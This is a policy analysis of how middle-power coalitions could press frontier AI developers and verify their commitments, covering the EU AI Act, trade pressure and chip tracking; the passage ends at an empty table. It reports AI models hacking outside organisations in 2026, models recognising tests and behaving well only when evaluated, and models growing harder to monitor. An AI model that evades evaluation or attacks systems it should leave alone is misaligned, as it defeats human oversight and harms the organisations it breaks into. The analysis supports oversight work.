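Suppose a developer would lose 10 if the coalition acted and 4 by complying. It should comply if it thinks the chance of action is above 40%. If another supplier could make up half the loss from coalition action, the chance would have to be above 80%. But if the developer would lose only 1 by complying, and still faced the full loss of 10, any chance above 10% would be enough. A coalition with too little leverage to stop a company's largest training runs may therefore still have enough to get incident reports from it.

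The first premise has good support. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of the research institute RAND expects the United States and China to keep depending on others for resources, components and markets. He also expects the gap between them and emerging powers to grow, because no emerging power has the full combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy.

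The second premise is weaker because withholding would hurt some members more than others. If a coalition held back chip-making machines, the Netherlands would lose a large export business, while Norway would lose almost nothing. The fourth premise has a similar problem, since a government that blocks a popular model also takes it away from its own hospitals and firms. A developer that knows this may doubt that the government would carry out the threat.

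### Five assets

The European Union has the largest market of any likely coalition member, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to it. Elsewhere each government controls its own market, and many would need new laws to exclude a model on safety grounds. A ban takes effect quickly, but the investigation before it can take months. A ban mainly puts pressure on companies, though their home government may retaliate.

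Governments can also use their power as customers. According to Brookings, European public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. It proposes that middle powers commit part of their purchasing to suppliers that meet shared conditions. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy any model that hasn't been independently evaluated, without banning its sale to others. International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers but make exceptions for security.

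Chip-making equipment is the asset that worries the US government most. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this monopoly a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Japan and South Korea supply materials, wafers and the fast memory that AI processors need. The companies own these products and their governments license the exports, but US export rules also apply to some foreign equipment made with American technology.

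A ban on lithography machines would work slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have and data centres would keep their chips. Withholding memory would work faster, since every new AI processor needs some. Either step would put pressure on the American government as well as on companies. But a Dutch ban would first affect factories such as those in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Of the three supplier countries, only the Netherlands signed the September call at its launch.

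Brookings argues that middle powers should not use these positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. That is sensible advice for everyday diplomacy, but dependence restrains Washington only if Washington thinks the supplies could stop.

Sites and energy are easier to offer than to withhold. Host governments control land, permits and power supplies, and companies want all three. Chatham House reports that the United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data centre network. Gulf state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment*.

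A new data-centre campus takes years to build, so an offer of land works slowly. A host could cut the power in minutes, but few companies would build there again. The host also gains little control over the models because, as the Atlantic Council points out, legal authority over a model follows the company that owns it, wherever the model runs. Foreign sites can also be attacked. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates.

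Research talent is a weak tool for a coalition. The United States and China have nearly 70% of the world's top AI researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*. The remaining researchers could staff several good laboratories, but democratic governments cannot order them to stay in their countries. Governments can pay for research posts and block foreign takeovers, but these measures take years to show results. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

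A government can offer diplomatic legitimacy by endorsing someone else's rules or joining their organisation, and withhold it by refusing. Each government can make that decision alone and in a day. Companies care little about diplomatic legitimacy, but both frontier states do. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and the American-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories. Kazakhstan joined both and also signed the September call.

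Reuters reported in August that a draft State Department letter described Pax Silica as incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project that has nothing to do with China. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. If it did, it was telling governments that their signatures have value and that it may punish them for signing elsewhere.

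| Asset | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | Whom it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access and public purchasing | European Commission; national governments | Months, mostly for investigation | Companies |
| Chip equipment, materials and memory | Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, under export licences | Months for memory, years for machines | Governments and companies |
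| Sites and energy | Host governments and utilities | Years to offer, minutes to cut off | Companies |
| Research talent | The researchers themselves | Years | Companies, slightly |
| Diplomatic legitimacy | Each government | Days | Governments, slightly |

### The AI Act in its first months

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Act binds any company selling such models in Europe, including Meta, which signed neither the Paris Call nor the EU's voluntary code of practice.

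The Commission began with formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

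In October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). No Chinese developers have joined the Paris Call, but European law gives those outside China a way to question them without waiting for the Chinese government.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

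If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then run its own evaluation of the model. After that it can order changes, restrict the model's sale or fine the developer. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged European leaders to be ready to take all of these steps. They also wanted the Union to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own declarations.

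That capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have fined a developer under these powers or forced a model off the market. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, but Chloé Touzet of the French group SaferAI told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

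The law also has limited reach over models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules to a model in testing unless it escaped and affected the European market. On that reading, the law would apply only after the damage was done. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale, which would exclude the stage at which the year's best-known incidents began.

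### What a fine is worth

The ceiling on fines is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the ceiling is €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' turnover.

Suppose the same company expects a new model to raise its sales by a fifth, or €10 billion a year. Each day of delay would then cost it about €27 million in sales, so a 55-day delay would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine.

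Suppose an independent evaluation would delay the worldwide release by four weeks and cost the company about €770 million. If a fine is the company's only worry, it does better to skip the evaluation unless it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above about one in two. A regulator that has never fined anyone may struggle to convince the company that the chance is that high.

The estimate is rough. Lost sales overstate the damage from a delay because the company also saves the money it would have spent running the model, but they leave out customers who switch to a rival for good. If evaluators can work while the company finishes its own tests, there may be no delay, and complying would then cost the company little. A coalition therefore has a strong reason to ask for early access instead of a waiting period after the model is finished.

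Exclusion from the market is a more serious threat than the fine. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, exclusion would lose it €10 billion a year. It should accept the delay, which would cost €770 million, if it saw even an 8% chance of exclusion. The Commission can exclude the company, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), but doing so would anger European customers as well as the company.

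A developer could also hold the model back only in Europe. On the same assumptions, it would forgo about €150 million by waiting four weeks. Europeans would get a tested model a month late, while everyone else was already using the untested one. European law would more or less protect Europe, but it would not change the release that concerned the September signatories. Other large markets would have to set the same condition to change that release.

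### American pressure on European rules

Washington objected to European digital rules long before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. In December 2025, shortly after the EU fined Elon Musk's X €120 million, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among them. It warned other countries considering similar rules to expect the same response, according to Observador's *Washington ameaça UE com retaliações se regulamentação digital europeia não evoluir* (2025).

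In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law for digital platforms. The next day Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, announced a trade investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

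None of these disputes was about the AI Act, but its fines would fall on some of the same companies. The Commission sent its first AI requests only a month after Trump's threat, so the threat did not stop enforcement from starting. But requesting information commits the Commission to little, so a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a better test of whether American pressure has made it cautious.

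Tariffs take longer to impose than they did in 2025. After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, the Trump administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act, which requires an investigation. In *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*, Mason expected a new inquiry into the fines to take months, though Trump could revive an old one on digital taxes.

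In late November the US trade office proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including Japan and South Korea. The proposed rates are 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese ones, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity, according to Stan's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (2026), so the proposal should not be counted as retaliation for digital rules. It does, however, give Washington something else to trade for concessions on those rules.

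The congressional elections in November did little to remove the threat of American retaliation, because a president can impose Section 301 tariffs without asking Congress. European officials still hope that American politics will help them. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, according to Uuk.

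### Making market access conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to extend the European approach. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on limits to development before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

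Combining markets would give developers more to lose by releasing a model elsewhere first. The plan also needs no permission from Washington or Beijing, and members could begin with demands that are easy for developers to meet. Its weakness is that several countries on the list have shown no wish to regulate this way. ECFR cites Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch rules as examples.

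Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, makes a broader objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He wants safety advocates to appeal to each country's national interests rather than to global governance. A minister who accepts worse access to AI for the world's benefit may not stay in office long enough to enforce the condition. But testing can also serve a national interest, because a government about to put a model into its power grid has its own reasons to find out whether the model is safe.

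### Helping the United States in return for access

The research organisation Forethought published a plan based on much bolder assumptions. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and thinks the United States could end up producing 99% of the world's output. It therefore argues that middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China and should demand lasting access to the best AI in exchange.

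Forethought suggests several ways to make that access harder to withdraw. Middle powers could host secure data centres for the leading companies, become large customers and buy shares in them. They could also support American foreign policy. Forethought says they should build a relationship with China too, so that they have an alternative if Washington refuses. Ultimately that would mean threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, an idea Forethought concedes is far outside mainstream politics.

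The plan's second stage is to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other countries. Forethought admits this would be very hard to verify and might require the US government to hand power to AI permanently. Few governments would agree to that, and people worried about losing control of AI would probably be the first to object.

Even the first stage depends on a threat that allies would find hard to make. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, so Washington may not believe that they would supply advanced chips to China, its main rival. The threat is also counterproductive for safety, because carrying it out would speed up China's frontier developers. *Digital swing states* proposes a milder threat, that middle powers would switch to models anyone can download. This is more believable, but it gives them little leverage if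 those models are much worse than the ones they replace.

A bargain for access also needs precise terms. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an executive order gives the American government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and by late May 2026 a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Access that arrives two months late might be little use to a bank under attack. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to put guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, in a formal agreement.

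The plan would secure access more directly than it would secure testing. Forethought wants middle powers to demand a slowdown if the United States approaches total dominance, but thinks Washington may refuse. A coalition could ask for evaluation rights in the same bargain, but would have to give up something else.

### Building together

ECFR's plan for pooled development includes shared computing centres, with partners paying to use Europe's gigafactories, and joint research on cheaper ways to develop advanced AI. Brookings proposes a more cautious plan, "modular sovereignty", which would pool expensive work such as large training runs and testing but leave each country to build its own applications. The plan would focus on robotics and critical infrastructure, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

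Brookings estimates that this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European and national funds can supply. Leicht estimates that a frontier project run by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview that Tom Reed introduced. That averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together planned to invest in 2026.

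Besides money, the project would need an effective organization. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivering aircraft and firm orders, while Gaia-X spent years on standards and produced no rival to the American providers. Brookings recommends supermajority voting on major spending so that no single member can block it. The project would also start with American hardware, because Japan's Noetra initiative, which Brookings proposes to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

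Forethought advises middle powers against trying to build their own frontier models because catching up looks too hard. In a February 2026 paper, Leicht and Ball advised them to compete in adopting AI instead of building it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), though Leicht has also argued for building it. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends importing frontier systems on negotiated terms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* replies to such advice, in effect, that a country without its own models must choose between dependence and weakness.

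For a coalition that wants outside checks, the main benefit of a shared model would be having a fallback. A government can more credibly refuse an untested American system if its hospitals have an adequate alternative, even one that is a year behind. A fallback model could be well short of the frontier and would cost much less than $500 billion. A project that did reach the frontier would add another developer to the race, and its members would have to accept the same inspections they demand of others.

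### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The most drastic plan, proposed in 2025, is a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Its supporters coined the term "Vassal's Wager" for the alternative they reject, in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes its ally will respect its sovereignty if it wins. Forethought's plan is a conditional version of that wager.

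Under the proposal, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and block imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would follow the same rules, so that outsiders could predict the response and could not blame one government for it.

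The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together could just about reach both thresholds. Supporters expect trade restrictions to draw in more countries as the group grows, until a superpower would rather join than face isolation.

The plan is based on a graver view of the danger than the others are, and it can proceed without Washington or Beijing acting first. But it requires the largest concession a frontier state could make, so by the leverage argument it needs the largest and most believable threat. Its supporters acknowledge that a government convinced it is close to superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. For that case the plan relies on the threat of force, which could start the war that the agreement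 is meant to prevent. No government is known to have endorsed the proposal.

### Pressing members one at a time

A frontier state can split a coalition by threatening individual members or by offering them access separately. Critics of the prevention plan pointed out that the United States can make early defection attractive to one government at a time. Trump's tariff threat of June 2026, for example, targeted individual European countries planning a tax rather than the European Union as a whole.

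Suppose five countries each value an agreement at 6, and Washington threatens one of them with losses of 8 if it stays in the coalition. That country would be 2 worse off by staying, so it leaves, and Washington can then make the same threat to the next country.

One of the prevention plan's supporters accepted the objection, said the first version had not dealt with it, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a penalty of 5 would keep the country in, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. But heavy penalties hold only countries that have already joined, and they make joining riskier. A government that foresaw the American threat would then have good reason never to join.

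He also replied that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. If leaders believe that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence, no trade concession will tempt them to leave the coalition. This is true of leaders who hold that belief, but as of late 2026 few governments speak as if they do.

Sharing the losses may be more practical. If the five countries split the targeted member's loss of 8, each bears 1.6 and still gains 4.4 from the agreement. Members could promise in advance to buy the victim's exports or lend it computing power. Brookings recommends similar preparations, including reserves of chips and software that can move between suppliers. The arrangement fails if Washington can sustain threats against all five at once, because each would then face the full loss of 8.

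The European Union is better protected from US pressure than a looser coalition because no member can withdraw from the AI Act without leaving the Union. A country that joined the September call can drop out of further work without telling anyone. Washington can still press EU governments to soften the AI Act or to complain about a particular fine.

### Which future suits which strategy

The four strategies rest on different assumptions about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and the size of the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The resulting scenarios are Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The table gives rough judgements of the strategies based on these two variables.

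| Progress | Gap | Strategy with the best prospects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Help in return for access, backed by control of a scarce component | Washington has strong reasons to restrict its best models anyway |
| Fast | Small | Conditional market access | Dangerous abilities soon spread to many developers |
| Slow | Large | Pooled development, with market conditions in the meantime | Money and dependence on American chips |
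| Slow | Small | Conditional market access | Governments feel little urgency |

When the gap between the best models and their alternatives is small, a government can turn away a developer that refuses testing and buy a model that is nearly as good. This makes conditions on market access easy to enforce against any one company. But if free models are also nearly as capable as the best ones, conditions on a few large companies cover less of the danger, because anyone can download a model that no regulator has seen.

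A large gap reverses this. There are few developers to check, but turning one away hurts much more. If progress is fast, a regulator may still be investigating one model when its successor arrives, and a shared project that takes four years will probably be out of date before it finishes. If progress is slow, regulation and shared projects both have time to work.

None of the four futures suits the prevention coalition well. Slow AI progress gives it time to recruit members, but the danger then seems distant. Fast progress makes the danger obvious but leaves too little time to recruit countries that account for a fifth of the world's economy. The coalition's supporters therefore want governments to start before they are sure which future they face.

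Winter-Levy considers control of a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. Such positions take decades to build, as Taiwan's did after it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Most of the September signatories have no chokepoint and cannot build one before the Geneva summit. But they have customers and public contracts, which they could use together to demand the easier promises, such as early access for evaluators and prompt incident reports.

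## How commitments on frontier AI could be verified

If a company promises a coalition early access for evaluators or prompt incident reports, the members need a way to check whether it keeps the promise. The evidence they need depends on the promise. They can learn a fair amount about tests and accidents from published reports and from organisations that an AI agent has attacked. To check a limit on training, they would have to look for chips and electricity use. If a company promises to wait before using a new model to build its successor, almost all the evidence of whether it waited is inside the company.

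### Testing before release

Suppose a developer promises that independent evaluators will examine each new model before its public release. An outsider can check the timing by comparing the date of the evaluators' report with the release date. Checking that the evaluators tested the same version the developer released is harder, because the developer can keep training a model after the evaluation.

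A digital fingerprint would help show that the model customers are using is the one evaluators tested. Ordinary software can turn a model's weights into a short string of characters that changes completely if even one weight changes. The evaluators record the string when they test the model, and someone later computes it again for the deployed model. If the strings match, the models are the same. The string reveals nothing about how the model works.

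The second computation has to run on the company's machines, so a dishonest company could run the software on the tested model while another model answers customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Some Nvidia chips already have one. The study comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they doubt that existing chips could resist such an attack. The chips may still be good enough for the promises in the Paris Call, since a company has less money than a government and less reason to attack its own hardware.

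Developers also update their models after release, and every update changes the fingerprint. An agreement would need to specify which updates require a new test.

Matching fingerprints would show that the evaluators tested the right model, but the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the company's own assessment and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

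Suppose that in 5% of real tasks a model would attack a system it should leave alone, and that evaluators give it 200 test tasks. If it treats them all as real, the evaluators will almost certainly see an attack. If it recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those, only the other 20 can reveal an attack, and the chance of seeing one falls to 64%. If it recognises 98%, the chance is 19%. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by replaying tasks from real customers, but they can't be sure how many the model still recognises.

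Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared testing AI models before release with the technical inspections that aircraft must pass, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The comparison supports requiring tests but is less useful for judging their results, because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being tested.

### Reporting serious incidents

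The breaches of 2026 became known in several ways, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A government that relied on Google to disclose the break-ins would have waited about four months, and perhaps longer if the newspaper had not inquired.

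A coalition can estimate how many incidents a developer leaves out by comparing two lists. Suppose the developer reports 40 incidents in a year that affected organisations in member states. Those organisations independently list 20, and 10 incidents appear on both lists. The developer reported half of the incidents on the organisations' list, so it probably reported about half of all incidents. This suggests that there were about 80 incidents and the developer left out about 40.

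The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice both sides will notice the most dramatic attacks, so the lists will overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the true total will probably be higher than 80. The developer and the coalition also need to define an incident the same way. The method exposes no trade secrets. Coalition members can keep their own list without anyone's consent, but they also need the developer's list, which might come from a voluntary promise or from official records. Business Standard notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious incidents.

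Comparing lists doesn't work for accidents that harm nobody outside the company, so evidence of those has to come from logs, embedded evaluators or staff. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective because they have a long record in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of breach.

The success of whistleblower programs depends on how safe employees feel reporting. If 30 employees know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 79%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 45%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real chances could be higher or lower.

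In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

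The whistleblower channels planned under the Paris Call would let governments receive whistleblowers' reports, but Canada and France can protect people only under their own laws. An engineer in California who contacts a ministry in Ottawa could still lose their job or face a lawsuit at home. A coalition could help somewhat by paying legal costs and offering a visa and a job.

### What a training run looks like from outside

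A limit on training would cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a single model. Each chip is assumed to perform 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, and to draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. At that rate, it performs about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
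|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs an industrial site with its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power of the largest AI data centres. A coalition could do the same without anyone's permission, and the pictures would reveal little beyond a site's location and size.

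But a training run may not be visible even when its site is. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could use less than 1% of its power. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about as much electricity as a large supermarket and needs about 36 eight-chip servers, which fit in one room.

A grid operator can see how a site's electricity demand changes from hour to hour, and training a model often produces a different pattern from answering customers' queries. However, the site's operator can disguise training by running meaningless computations, and Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would be unreliable against a determined government. The records also belong to utilities in the host country, so outsiders would need consent or espionage to get them.

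### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres but fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number in a register, every later owner would report where it keeps the chip, and inspectors would visit to check whether the chips are at the reported locations.

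Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 290 of the 29,000 chips at a site (1%), enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 100 days. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They need to choose the numbers themselves and make sure that nobody has put a false label on an older chip. Cameras and seals can then show whether chips leave between visits.

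This kind of inspection needs no new technology and reveals the size and layout of a site, but not the models on it. A register also reveals who owns how much computing power, information that companies prefer to keep private. The larger difficulty is that owners bought millions of chips before any register existed. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million, enough for about 45 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

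A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a coded question, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A slow answer proves little, because the owner can add a delay. The check also fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine closer to the server.

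In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software for this purpose. A version that a government could not defeat is further away. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that chips with strong enough security would take at least two more years, and none seems to be in wide use. At the end of November 2026, the US Congress was still negotiating a bill to require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

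Middle powers could register the chips on their own territory without waiting for Congress. That would cover only a small share of the world's chips, but it would test the registration procedure and make it harder for a foreign company to move a large training run to a member state unnoticed.

### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of how the chips have been used. One way to get it is to repeat a sample of the work. The developer logs every job and saves snapshots of a model as it trains. The inspectors pick a job at random, start from one snapshot, repeat the computation with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. The two should match, apart from small rounding differences.

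If the verifier recomputes one job in 20, chosen at random, it has a 5% chance of catching a breach confined to a single job. If the breach is spread over 60 jobs, the chance of catching it rises to about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If recomputing exposed a false description only half the time, that chance would fall to 78%. A cheat would try to pack the breach into as few jobs as possible, so the rules should require the work to be divided into pieces of equal size before the verifier chooses which to recompute.

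About 1,450 chips could recompute one job in 20 from a site with 29,000. Secrecy is a greater obstacle than computing power, because whoever repeats a job needs the developer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall order" and nobody has built one.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has declared every job. Inspectors can test this by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. At a site of 29,000 chips, a 10²⁶ run would use all the capacity for 100 days, so its omission would be obvious. A 10²⁴ run would use only 1% of the capacity over the same period, and the developer could hide it by claiming that 1% of the chips were under repair. A lower limit therefore requires much more accurate accounts.

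Inspectors could limit large training runs by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions send out little more than text. A site could group its chips in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to everything else. The chips could still serve customers, but using them together for a large training run would be very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would have to be on site but would have no access to code.

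### Waiting before a model builds its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for a legal speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. This would give researchers time to study the new model before it is used to speed up work on the next one.

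Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve the next generation. It may still use the model for security and safety research once it has judged internal use safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

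To verify the 14-day wait, an outsider would need to know when training finished, which jobs used the model afterwards and what those jobs were for. Even the finish date is uncertain, because developers save copies during training, and one from a week before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If the wait starts only when the company declares training complete, its researchers could use that copy before then. The wait should apply to saved copies too.

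Logs could show which jobs used the model. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If a new model stayed on one of these clusters during the 14-day wait, evaluators would have far fewer records to examine. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Amodei does not promise in his essay that anyone will check the wait, log the jobs or publish the log.

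Evaluators would find the purpose of a job hardest to judge. A tool that removes misleading examples from training data, for instance, may make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and works inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) described embedding evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of AI development, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could read the logs and ask researchers what a computing job was for. Companies are reluctant to grant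 this access in full because it exposes nearly all their secrets.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi considers the arrangements at the leading companies useful but short of the employee-like access those companies promised.

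A coalition could ask for less information than METR saw. After each waiting period, the evaluators could answer a few fixed questions, such as whether any capability research had used the new model. Warhead inspectors in the British-Norwegian exercises received about as little information, from a green or red light. The answers would reveal almost nothing about the research, but their reliability would depend on the evaluators' access and independence.

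A company's temptation to cheat depends on how much the wait would slow it down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it covered every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These are middle values from a very uncertain model. Even so, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that secretly skipped a long wait could gain time equal to a good part of that gap.

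Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Outsiders can't see the training begin and, as Tech Trenches objects, never saw the original schedule. Their one piece of evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so a coalition could ask companies with public shareholders to put other promises in such filings, which foreign ministries can also read.

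### How ready the methods are

The table compares the methods as of late 2026. Its judgements on readiness are approximate.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals about secrets | Readiness in 2026 | Usable without the frontier state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
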